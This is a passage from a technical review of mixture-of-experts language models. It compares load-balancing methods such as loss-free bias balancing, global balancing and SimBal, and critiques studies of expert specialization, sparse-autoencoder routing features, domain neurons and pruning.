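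DeepSeek reached a similar result by another route. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, start from the objection that a balancing loss adds gradients that have nothing to do with predicting text. In their method, called loss-free balancing, each expert has a bias $b_i$, a number that starts at zero and that gradient training does not touch. Each training step then runs as follows:

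1. The router computes its usual score $s_i$ for each expert and picks the $k$ experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$.
2. The layer weights the chosen experts' outputs by the original scores $s_i$, without the bias.
3. After the batch, the training program counts the tokens $c_i$ that each expert received and the average count $\bar c$.
4. It lowers the bias of every expert above the average by a fixed amount $u$, usually 0.001, and raises the bias of every expert below it by the same amount:

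$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

Suppose a token scores 0.612 for an overloaded expert and 0.610 for an underused one. After two steps the biased scores are 0.610 and 0.612, and the token changes experts. A token that scores 0.7 and 0.5 would need more than 100 such steps. Loss-free balancing therefore first moves the tokens whose scores for the two experts are closest. The bias has to come from earlier batches, because a bias based on the current text would carry information about tokens the model has yet to predict.

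Wang, Gao and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary balancing loss on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Perplexity fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. Balance improved far more. In the smaller model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more tokens than an even share with the loss, but only 4% more with the bias. The researchers did not examine expert use by domain.

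The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two models with 16 billion parameters, one trained with a loss that evened out expert use within each sequence and the other with loss-free balancing over the whole batch. On three domains of the Pile, expert load varied more between domains in the loss-free model, and this held across all layers. The report charts each expert's load relative to an even share but gives no summary statistic and does not control for vocabulary, so this is again evidence of routing preference.

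That comparison changes two things at once, the method and the stretch of text. DeepSeek separated them by training smaller models with a third option, a balancing loss computed over the whole batch:

| Model size | Loss over each sequence | Loss over the batch | Loss-free over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3B | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

The two batch-wide methods reached the same validation loss, so the amount of text over which load is balanced matters much more than the choice between a loss and a bias. When Qiu and colleagues updated the bias from only four sequences at a time, perplexity was 8.52, worse than with the ordinary micro-batch loss. With 512 sequences it was 8.08. A bias computed from so few sequences probably reflects the subject of the last micro-batch, so after a batch of code it would push tokens away from the code experts even if the next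 batch were prose.

DeepSeek's gain of 0.005 corresponds to about 0.5% in perplexity, several times less than the Qwen team's. Part of the gap may be because the Qwen team averaged perplexity over specialized texts, such as Chinese law and mathematics solutions, on which domain experts should help most.

Specialized experts can also slow training and serving. In the Qwen team's 43-billion-parameter model, global balancing slowed each training step by 5.8%. About one percentage point of this came from communication, and most of the rest from devices waiting for an expert overloaded by the text at hand. Adding back a micro-batch loss with 1% of the global loss's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, with little harm to perplexity. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very small loss over each sequence, which is why Li calls it inaccurate to describe the model as having no balancing loss. When users send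 mostly code or mostly Chinese, the experts for that text become bottlenecks, so DeepSeek serves the model with extra copies of experts.

### Why global balancing failed in ST-MoE

Balancing over the whole batch usually gave Zoph and colleagues worse balance and a worse model. A likely reason is that ST-MoE caps the number of tokens per expert within each group of sequences, while global balancing lets the load within a group become uneven. If a group consisted of code, the code expert's cap would exclude most of its tokens, and the model would lose computation where that expert was useful. Balance measured within groups would also look worse by design.

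Qiu and colleagues and DeepSeek both trained without dropping tokens, so neither showed how global balancing works in a capped model. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), which compares many expert configurations, gives this explanation some indirect support. It found that processing every token improved performance except with 1,024 experts, where the caps did about as well. It also suggests that earlier work without the option of processing every token may have needed the bias method to avoid dropping tokens without weighting the balancing loss too heavily. ST-MoE differed from the later models in other ways, including its blank-filling task and small balancing groups, and no experiment has isolated the effect of the caps.

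### Training with no balancing

Even if balancing over short stretches hinders specialization, a model pretrained with no balancing at all collapses onto a few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an OLMoE model without the balancing loss, and its first layer used only one or two experts. After only a few billion tokens, it also had higher training and validation loss than the same model trained with balancing, even with the balancing term left out of the comparison. Its imbalance spiked early and then shrank slowly, so a longer run might have recovered some experts, but they do not show one that did.

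Wang, Gao and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied the weight of the loss from 0.01 down to zero. Small weights led to collapse, and large ones made predictions clearly worse. *Slicing and Dicing* finds similar results across a wide range of settings, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.01 and bias steps from 0 to 0.001. At every scale, the smallest weight combined with no bias performed worst. With many experts, however, loss-free balancing lowered performance, which is surprising given that DeepSeek-V3 uses it with 256 routed experts per layer.

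Once pretraining has spread the work out, the balancing loss matters much less. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to follow instructions with and without it. Average benchmark scores were 54.0 without the loss and 52.8 with it, and after further training on human preferences they were 57.7 and 57.1. The experts did not collapse when the model was fine-tuned without the loss. OLMoE's loss has a minimum of 8 instead of 1, because Muennighoff and colleagues count all eight experts that run on each token. After fine-tuning without the loss, its value fell from 12.22 to 12.16 on the fine-tuning data but rose from 13.85 to 14.85 on code from GitHub, so expert use on code became somewhat more concentrated.

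### Letting the experts choose

Another way to avoid the loss is *expert choice* routing, in which experts choose tokens instead of tokens being routed to experts. Each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from a stretch of text, choosing those that score highest for it, so the load is exactly even. Muennighoff and colleagues found that this trained about 20% faster than ordinary routing but gave a worse model for the same number of tokens. It is also hard to use for generating text, because experts would have to choose among tokens that do not exist yet.

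The competition also causes a problem in training. Whether an expert accepts the fifth word of a sentence depends on how well the later words score, so the model can learn something about those words from the fifth word's route. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that in a model with nine sparse layers, running 2 of 16 experts per token on average, routes can carry more than 50 bits per token, more than enough to identify the next word. In their experiment, shrinking the stretch of text to 512 tokens produced a suspicious drop in loss of about 10%, and shuffling the tokens first largely removed it. A fixed quota over a short stretch is also the strictest form of balancing, because a code expert could not take more than its quota from a page of code, however well the tokens suited it.

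### Does the usual loss make experts redundant?

Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, argue that load balancing makes experts redundant by making routing unstable. A router trained to spread tokens evenly gives many experts nearly equal probabilities, so a small change in a token's vector can send the token to a different expert. Because vectors change quickly early in training, similar tokens go to many different experts, and those experts learn the same things.

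Their alternative, SimBal, does not count tokens at all. It adds a loss on the router matrix itself:

$$L_{\text{SimBal}} = \left\| W_r W_r^{\top} - I \right\|_1$$

The loss is zero when the rows of $W_r$, one for each expert, all have length one and are at right angles to each other. No expert can then win most tokens just because its row is longer. Omi and colleagues say such a router preserves the similarity between tokens, but it does so only in the directions the rows span, at most 32 of 1,536 in their larger model.

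They trained two models that had 32 experts per layer and used four per token. SimBal kept all experts in use over the validation set, as the usual loss did, and lowered perplexity from 14.09 to 13.69 in the smaller model and from 8.52 to 8.30 in the larger. SimBal reached the usual loss's final result with about 36% fewer tokens.

To measure redundancy, they fed the same tokens to every expert and averaged the cosine similarity between the outputs of each pair. In the larger model's least redundant layer, the average was 0.024 under the usual loss and 0.003 under SimBal. The average also rose for most of training under the usual loss but stayed nearly flat under SimBal.

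The difference is consistent, but similarity was low to begin with. A cosine of 0.024 corresponds to an angle of 88.6 degrees, so even the supposedly redundant experts produced outputs almost at right angles. The measure also includes each expert's output on tokens it would never receive in practice. Omi and colleagues chose it over disabling experts because it takes less computation. They did not test whether one expert could replace another or whether either scheme produced domain experts.

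An extra comparison on their smaller model bears more directly on the batch question. They measured what share of a layer's experts ran at least once in a sequence:

| Balancing | Perplexity | Share of experts used per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 14.09 | 100% |
| SimBal | 13.69 | 100% |
| Loss-free | 13.71 | 51% |
| Loss-free plus usual loss | 14.15 | 99.7% |

With loss-free balancing, each sequence used about half of the experts, as one would expect if each sequence has a subject and the router responds to it. Adding the usual loss made each sequence use nearly all the experts and raised perplexity by 0.45. But SimBal predicted as well as loss-free balancing even though each sequence used every expert at least once. Better prediction therefore doesn't require each document to use only a few experts, and lower perplexity alone is poor evidence of specialization by subject.

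### Losses that push experts apart

Developers can also keep the balancing loss and add terms that encourage experts to differ. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds two. The orthogonality loss penalizes the part of each expert's output that lies along the output of another expert running on the same token, so it is zero when the outputs are at right angles. The variance loss rewards variation in each expert's routing scores across tokens, so that the expert scores high on some tokens and low on others.

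Guo and colleagues applied the losses only in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMoE 16B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, each with about 16 billion parameters, on 6,000 examples per benchmark, using small add-on weights (LoRA) in the router and experts. Compared with the usual loss, the new terms cut the overlap between experts' tokens by up to 45% and left load balance almost unchanged. Benchmark scores mostly rose. DeepSeekMoE's score on GSM8K went from 15.7 to 35.0, although another baseline, in the style of ST-MoE, reached 30.1.

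Qwen's evidence that balancing itself causes overlap is inconsistent. They report that the model with only the balancing loss had higher routing variance than the model with no extra losses. Its silhouette coefficient, which measures how cleanly each expert's tokens cluster, was also more than 0.05 higher. They conclude that the model without the losses was more specialized, but both results, as reported, suggest the opposite. Their finding that removing the balancing loss improved fine-tuned scores is easier to accept because Muennighoff and colleagues found the same in OLMoE.

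The orthogonality loss compares only experts that run together on one token, so it doesn't discourage two experts that never run together from doing the same job on different tokens. It also doesn't favour dividing the experts by subject over dividing them by grammar.

Still, a balanced load and distinct experts are compatible in principle. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that, for a layer running one expert per token, a perfectly even division of tokens exists even when the experts' outputs are orthogonal. The paper distinguishes balancing, which constrains how much a model uses each expert, from its added losses, which constrain what the experts learn. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a division.

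### What an even load leaves room for

Global balancing removes the penalty on using few experts for one document, but each expert still has a quota over the whole batch. In the four-expert example, code could make up 10% of the batch instead of half. If expert 1 then processed all the code and nothing else, and the other three shared the prose equally, the shares would be 10%, 30%, 30% and 30%, and the loss would be 1.12. The loss-balanced model might keep this split, since the penalty is small. With loss-free balancing, expert 1 would be below its 25% quota at every step, so its bias would keep rising until it received enough prose to fill the quota. It would still process all the code, but 60% of its tokens would be prose.

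So under global balancing, an expert can handle all of a rare subject, but it must also handle other text to fill its quota. The narrower the subject, the larger the share of other text. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro an expert's quota is about 1.6% of tokens. If virology made up one token in 10,000, an expert that ran on all of it would still run on other text more than 99% of the time, and deleting that expert would also remove whatever it had learned from that text. A common subject such as English web text has to be spread over many experts, because no expert can take more than its quota.

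Balancing load within each document is more restrictive than balancing it over a larger batch. A model that limits each document to a quarter of its experts, as EMO does with pools of 32 out of 128, would have a balancing loss of at least 4 if the loss were computed separately for each document, so EMO has to balance load globally.

It is less certain that the experts under global balancing have also learned different things, because almost all the evidence is about which experts run. Qiu and colleagues came closest to testing function in an experiment that changed the balancing partway through a 100,000-step run. Perplexity was 7.383 when load was balanced over two sequences throughout and 7.199 when it was balanced over 512 sequences throughout.

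| Change during training | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 → 512 sequences at step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 2 → 512 sequences at step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2 → 512 sequences at step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 512 → 2 sequences at step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Relaxing the constraint after a tenth of training recovered just over half of the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing settling early in training, as Muennighoff and colleagues had observed in OLMoE. Tightening the constraint halfway through training erased nearly all of the gain. If the experts had been interchangeable, spreading code and mathematics over more of them should have done little damage, so the result suggests that they had learned to do different work. But the model also had 50,000 more steps to adapt to the stricter rule, and its final score may reflect the harm done by that rule, regardless of how specialized the experts were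 when it was introduced. Disabling the busiest mathematics experts in a globally balanced model, and the same number in its micro-batch twin, would measure the difference directly. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor DeepSeek report doing so.

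## What experts and their neurons compute in recent open models

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns which experts the router picks, but several studies from 2026 examined what the chosen experts do. Two of them reached conclusions that seem incompatible. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, conclude that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, while Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert serves a collection of unrelated features. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team chose the examples it used to describe an expert.

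### Neurons that detect one concept

A neuron here is one entry of the longer intermediate vector inside a feed-forward network. In dense models, many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of neurons. Herbst and colleagues expected sparse routing to reduce superposition because each expert handles only part of the text.

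They tested this with sparse probing. For a concept such as "this token is a verb", they found the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a simple classifier on those $k$ neurons alone. If the classifier works with $k = 1$, a single neuron detects the concept. They scored the classifier by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the classifier flags).

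One study probed 12 models for 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. Probes on expert neurons often came close to their best score with a single neuron ($k = 1$), while probes on dense models usually needed several. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many active parameters. Among the sparse models, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B, which runs a sixteenth.

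However, the method favours sparse models, because Herbst and colleagues kept the best result for each concept from any layer and any expert. A dense model has one feed-forward network per layer, while Mixtral has 256 experts in total and Qwen3-30B has 6,144. The best of 6,144 candidates will tend to beat the best of 256 even if the experts are equally easy to interpret, so part of the trend with sparsity could come from the number of candidates.

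They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They started with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but the router can upset that balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a classifier that always answers "verb" has an F1 of 0.95. A high score may therefore be partly due to the router and not the neuron.

### A one-sentence label for each expert

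Herbst and colleagues then moved from neurons to whole experts. They measured an expert's effect on the residual stream at a token as its routing weight times the length of its output vector, $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$. This is a better measure than whether the expert was selected, because the router can pick an expert that then outputs almost nothing. For each expert, a language model wrote a one-sentence description based on the 20 passages where this measure peaked highest and the words that the expert's output made more likely. Another model then judged which passages fitted the description, out of 10 in which the expert was active and 10 in which it was not.

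They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B and three layers of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. The labels ranged from word fragments to narrow subjects:

| Expert | Role according to its label |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Continues patents and legal citations |
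| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 59 | Completes rules of role-playing games |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX environments and brackets |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Continues phrases after "and", "or" and "but" |
| Qwen3-30B, layer 44, expert 12 | Names Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

Herbst and colleagues call these experts *task experts*. Even when an expert works only in LaTeX, they consider "closes LaTeX brackets" a better description than "mathematics".

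To check whether the labels matched the experts' effects on the model's predictions, they had a language model write sentences from the labels, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each and estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert inactive 80% of the time.

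These figures are weak evidence. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so an expert usually ranks among the top eight if the router picks it and it raises the target word's score at all. The 80% is also unremarkable, since the router would skip any given expert 87.5% of the time if it spread tokens evenly. The useful evidence is that the router consistently picked the experts on their own sentences, so the labels do predict when an expert runs.

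The estimate also covers only an expert's direct effect on the final prediction, not its effect through later layers. It can't show whether another expert would do the same work if this one were missing. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal attribution, but they did not disable any experts in it.

### One narrow task, or several?

To support the labels with a measure that needs no language model, Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of related words, at five levels of detail from 10 clusters to 5,000. They compared each expert's distribution over the clusters, $P$, with the average for its layer, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

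$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with base-2 logarithms the score runs from 0 (the expert matches the layer) to 1 (no overlap). *The Expert Strikes Back* computes it both for the tokens an expert receives and for the words its output promotes. In late layers, the score for promoted words rose sharply, and it was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The paper argues that the experts must perform narrow tasks, because a broad domain specialist would have scored highly with 10 clusters. Its conference summary describes the debate over specialization as settled.

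The result does count against broad specialists, but it doesn't show that each expert has only one narrow task. Suppose a layer uses 10 broad topics equally, and each topic contains 500 of the 5,000 fine clusters. Three imaginary experts would score as follows:

| Words the expert promotes | Score with 10 clusters | Score with 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| All words in one broad topic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
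| One fine cluster | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Ten fine clusters, one in each topic | 0 | 0.99 |

An expert with one narrow task also concentrates on one broad topic, so it scores highly at both the coarse and fine levels. A low coarse score with a high fine score is more typical of an expert with several narrow tasks in unrelated topics. When the coarse clusters are unions of fine ones, the fine score is always at least as high as the coarse score, because merging clusters cannot raise the divergence. Only the size of the gap is therefore informative, and the large gap in OLMoE's late layers fits many unrelated tasks at least as well as it fits a single task.

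### Features that predict the router's choice

Lasy and colleagues studied the router's side of the question with *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks that split a model's vectors into more interpretable parts. For a token vector $x$, an autoencoder computes a much longer vector $z$ and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

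TopK keeps the largest few entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Because the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few entries, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for one recognizable pattern, such as words for injuries or the names of electronic components. Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders for OLMoE with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. They used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b.

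They then looked for the features that make the router pick a given expert. An expert runs only if its score beats the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. Lasy and colleagues call the difference between the two the routing margin, $m_i(x)$, and estimate how much feature $f$ adds to it:

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

Here $z_f$ is the feature's activation and $d_f$ is the direction it adds to the reconstructed vector. A feature ranks highly for an expert if it adds much more to the margin on tokens where the expert runs than on other tokens.

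The 20 highest-ranked features for each expert provide a test of domain specialization. Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features occupied. If experts specialized in a single domain, the features would all fall in one cluster. The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. If each feature landed in one of 50 equal clusters at random, the average would be

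$$50 \times \left(1 - 0.98^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts have *superposed specialization*, meaning that each expert handles a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated features. These features are slightly more related in theme than a random collection would be.

Both reference points are rough. One cluster is a very strict standard for a domain, because an expert in medicine could have features for anatomy, drugs and hospital records that fall into three of the 50 clusters. The random figure assumes clusters of equal size. If five large clusters contained 60% of the features, a random selection of features would fall into only about 12 clusters, and there would be little evidence of a theme. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. If several experts respond to the same topic, each of its features can be listed for only one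 of them, which may make the others' lists more varied. Even with these caveats, eleven clusters are far from a single subject.

They suggest that the router combines unrelated topics in one expert because related topics would interfere with each other. Many tokens in medical text involve both anatomy and disease, so an expert that handled both would have to run the two computations at the same time in the same weights. Anatomy and C++ almost never occur together, so an expert can use the same weights for either. They add that balancing load over small batches would have the same effect, because it spreads text on one subject across many experts.

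The interference argument comes from work on small artificial networks, and Lasy and colleagues did not test whether it explains their results. Putting related topics in the same expert could, however, have an advantage, because they often need the same computation, such as recognizing Latin medical terms. An expert that handled both anatomy and disease would have to learn it only once.

### How much does the subject of a text matter to the router?

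Lasy and colleagues also checked whether experts in gpt-oss-20b received a disproportionate share of tokens from any of 16 subsets of the Pile. For each expert and subset, they divided the subset's share of the expert's tokens by the subset's share of all tokens. If GitHub supplied 10% of all tokens and 30% of an expert's tokens, the ratio would be 3. Some experts had high ratios for GitHub or arXiv, but most ratios were close to 1 in the early, middle and late layers they checked.

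This is equivalent to OLMoE's domain measure divided by the expert's overall rate of use. By this measure, most experts in gpt-oss-20b are not specialists in a Pile subset, but each layer has 512 expert-subset pairs, so a few specialists would hardly affect the overall distribution. The analysis covers gpt-oss-20b and not OLMoE, so it doesn't contradict the strong arXiv preference that Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE.

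The features predicted routing better than token identity did. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier predicted which experts would run with an average F1 of 0.73 from the features, 0.30 from the token alone, and 0.36 from the token and the one before it. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the features gave 0.74 and the token alone 0.56, so token identity explains much more of the routing in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b. Accurate prediction also depended on using many features at once. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 was 0.28 when the classifier could use one active feature per token and 0.79 when it could use 128.

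### Why the two descriptions differ

Lasy and colleagues turned their features into descriptions as well, with a method they call RouterInterp. A language model received passages for each of an expert's 45 best features, including passages in which the feature was active but the expert did not run, and wrote a single description. Another model then used the description to guess which of 100 passages, 15 of them positive, involved the expert. A guesser that always said yes would have an F1 of 0.26. They also ran Herbst and colleagues' method under the same conditions:

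| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the expert's largest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens, without a language model | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Labels that scored above 0.8 in Herbst and colleagues' study scored about 0.3 on OLMoE in the study by Lasy and colleagues, who point out that the two scores are not directly comparable. Herbst and colleagues allowed looser matches and used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so answering yes every time would already score 0.67.

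The more important difference is where the positive passages came from. Herbst and colleagues took them from an expert's strongest activations, both to write the label and to test it. Suppose an expert has four equally frequent tasks, and its output vectors are twice as long for one of them. Nearly all of the top 20 passages will show that task. The label will describe it and pass a test on more passages of the same kind, with the other three tasks almost entirely left out. When Lasy and colleagues instead drew positive passages from everything the expert processed, the labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

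When the language model was instead given the passages that the router scored highest, its descriptions of gpt-oss-20b's experts became too broad. They matched 81% of the positive passages, but only 30% of the passages they matched were positive. How the examples were chosen therefore strongly affected whether the same experts looked narrow or general.

"Closes LaTeX brackets" is unlikely to be a complete description of an OLMoE expert, by the same arithmetic that applies to the model's apparent arXiv expert. Papers from arXiv can supply at most about 4% of the tokens that an expert with an average load processes, and LaTeX is not nearly common enough elsewhere to supply the other 96%. Either the expert writes almost nothing on most of its tokens, or it has other tasks.

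Lasy and colleagues' method has the opposite bias. It gives every feature in the top 20 equal weight, whether the feature accounts for a fifth of the expert's work or a thousandth. An expert with one dominant task and 19 rare ones would therefore look as varied as an expert with 20 equal tasks. The features also describe what the router responds to, not what the expert does. An expert that closes brackets might run on LaTeX, C++ and legal citations, which would appear as three unrelated clusters even though the expert performs a single operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by content or by the processing they need.

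The two results are therefore compatible. An expert can have many unrelated triggers and still have its strongest effect in one narrow situation. Researchers could measure how often this happens by sampling an expert's tokens at random and calculating what fraction of its total output size comes from tokens that fit its label. Neither study reports this fraction, but if it were usually high, "task expert" would be a fair description.

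### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

If experts are mixtures, a subject might still depend on particular neurons inside them. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for such neurons in six models. When expert $e$ runs on token $t$, neuron $i$ adds a vector to the layer's output. The length of that vector is the product of the routing weight $p^e(t)$, the size of the neuron's activation $a_i^e(t)$, and the length of the neuron's column in the expert's second weight matrix, $w_i^e$. For a collection of texts $D$, the neuron's importance is

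$$I_i^e(D) = \Big(\sum_{t \in D} \big[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \|w_i^e\|$$

A neuron scores highly if the router often picks its expert for those texts and the neuron then contributes a lot.

Zhou and colleagues used nine groups of texts. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only free text. They calculated each neuron's importance on 64 documents from each group, selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, and repeated this on 64 other documents. The table gives the overlap between the two sets for the same group, and between sets for different groups. Random sets would overlap by about 6%.

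| Model | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups | Enriched experts | Share of exclusive neurons in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66% | 16% | 16% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66% | 20% | 14% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 66% | 19% | 13% | 83% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 18% | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 23% | 66% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 17% | 72% |

Texts on the same subject rely on largely the same neurons, and texts on different subjects mostly do not. Zhou and colleagues tested whether vocabulary or routing could explain this difference. To test vocabulary, they counted only the 6 to 11 token types that appear in every group, and 74% to 91% of the gap between same-subject and different-subject overlap remained. If routing were responsible, the neurons inside an expert would have the same order of importance for every subject, and subjects would differ only in how many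 neurons they drew from each expert. The overlap between groups could then have been as high as 29% to 49%. The actual overlap was 31% of that ceiling in Qwen1.5-MoE and 56% to 63% of it in the other five models, so subjects that use the same expert rely on partly different neurons within it.

The last two columns show how a subject's neurons are spread over experts. Zhou and colleagues kept the neurons that were in the top set for exactly one group and called an expert *enriched* for a group if that group had a significantly larger share of the expert's exclusive neurons than of the whole layer's. For example, if code supplied 10% of the layer's exclusive neurons but 30% of one expert's, that expert would probably be enriched for code. Enriched experts made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of a group's exclusive neurons. (The introduction to the paper gives slightly different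 ranges from its detailed results, which are the source of these figures.)

The router also favoured these experts, but only moderately. In Qwen3-30B, the experts enriched for a group received 40% of that group's routing choices and 14% of those of other groups. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures were 27% and 23%, so there was hardly any preference. Studies of routing alone may have had such varied results because a modest preference can show up on one measure but not on another.

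A domain's top neurons depended heavily on the format of the text as well as its subject. Averaged over all six models and four sizes of neuron set, free text and multiple-choice questions in the same category shared 35% of their top neurons. Two samples with the same category and format shared 61% to 67%. A neuron that matters for medicine in both formats belongs to two groups, so it doesn't count as exclusive and drops out of the analysis, although it would be among the best candidates for storing medical knowledge.

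### Neurons change while routing stays stable

Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's routing settles early in training, but Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons inside the experts kept changing. They ranked neurons and whole experts by importance and measured the rank correlation between successive checkpoints, which is 1 if the order stays the same. The median correlation was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts in OLMoE, and 0.84 and 0.92 in OpenMoE. These small changes added up, and the average correlation for neurons between the first and last checkpoints of pretraining was 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

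Experts were also less stable over the whole run. In OpenMoE, the ranking of experts by number of tokens received had a correlation of only 0.19 between 200 billion and 1.1 trillion training tokens. This is difficult to reconcile with the early settling that Xue and colleagues inferred from the tokens "ed" and "an". Noise may explain part of the low correlation, because experts with nearly equal loads can easily swap ranks. The developers also changed the training data partway through.

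Fine-tuning had much less effect. The largest change came when developers first trained the models to follow instructions (0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model), and later stages left the order almost unchanged. Domain differences appeared early. After 20 billion tokens, neuron sets from the same group already overlapped far more than sets from different groups. The early division of tokens among experts therefore didn't determine what each expert's neurons would do.

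### Removing the least important neurons

Zhou and colleagues used the importance score to shrink models by deleting neurons instead of whole experts. Their method, RAMPr, ranks all the neurons in a layer together, so some experts lose many more neurons than others. One version adds up each neuron's importance across all domains. The other uses the neuron's highest relative importance in any single domain, which protects neurons that matter for only one domain.

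With a quarter of the routed neurons removed, the RAMPr version that adds up importance kept 91% to 98% of the original performance on average, depending on the model. With half removed, it kept 83% to 88% in four models but only 61% and 66% in Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Removing half the neurons cut memory use by 36% to 43% and made the models 17% to 39% faster at processing prompts, but barely faster at generating text. Results against REAP, which deletes whole experts, were mixed. On GLM-4.7-Flash with a quarter removed, the RAMPr version that protects single subjects averaged 71.9 against REAP's 69.0. On Qwen3-30B with half removed, REAP scored 60.8 and the better RAMPr version 52.7.

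The texts used to calculate neurons' importance can determine which abilities a model keeps after pruning. Zhou and colleagues removed half of Qwen3-30B's neurons. When they calculated importance on texts from eleven domains, the pruned model solved 0.6% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When they used only the five domains of free text, it solved 63.4%.

### Removing the most important neurons

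Zhou and colleagues' ablation experiment comes closer to testing whether a model's knowledge of a subject can be removed. For each group of texts, they set the top 10% of neurons in every layer to zero, or a random 10% as a control, and tested the model on tasks that matched the group. C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions, and PubMedQA is a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research.

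| Test | Neurons removed | Qwen3-30B: original / random / top | Qwen3.5-35B: original / random / top |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 87 / 84 / 0 | 98 / 93 / 0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics, free text | 76 / 76 / 0 | 97 / 97 / 1 |
| C-Eval | Chinese, free text | 83 / 81 / 30 | 84 / 83 / 77 |
| C-Eval | Chinese, multiple choice | 83 / 81 / 27 | 84 / 83 / 37 |
| PubMedQA | Medicine, free text | 69 / 63 / 36 | 65 / 60 / 53 |
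| PubMedQA | Medicine, multiple choice | 69 / 63 / 42 | 65 / 60 / 52 |

Across all six models, removing the matching neurons hurt performance more than removing random neurons in 94 of 96 comparisons. Both exceptions were on PubMedQA in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the score rose from 15% to 35% in one case and 46% in the other. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and removing neurons only changed which answer it gave most often. Always answering "yes" would score 55%, so PubMedQA is a poor measure of medical knowledge for several of these models.

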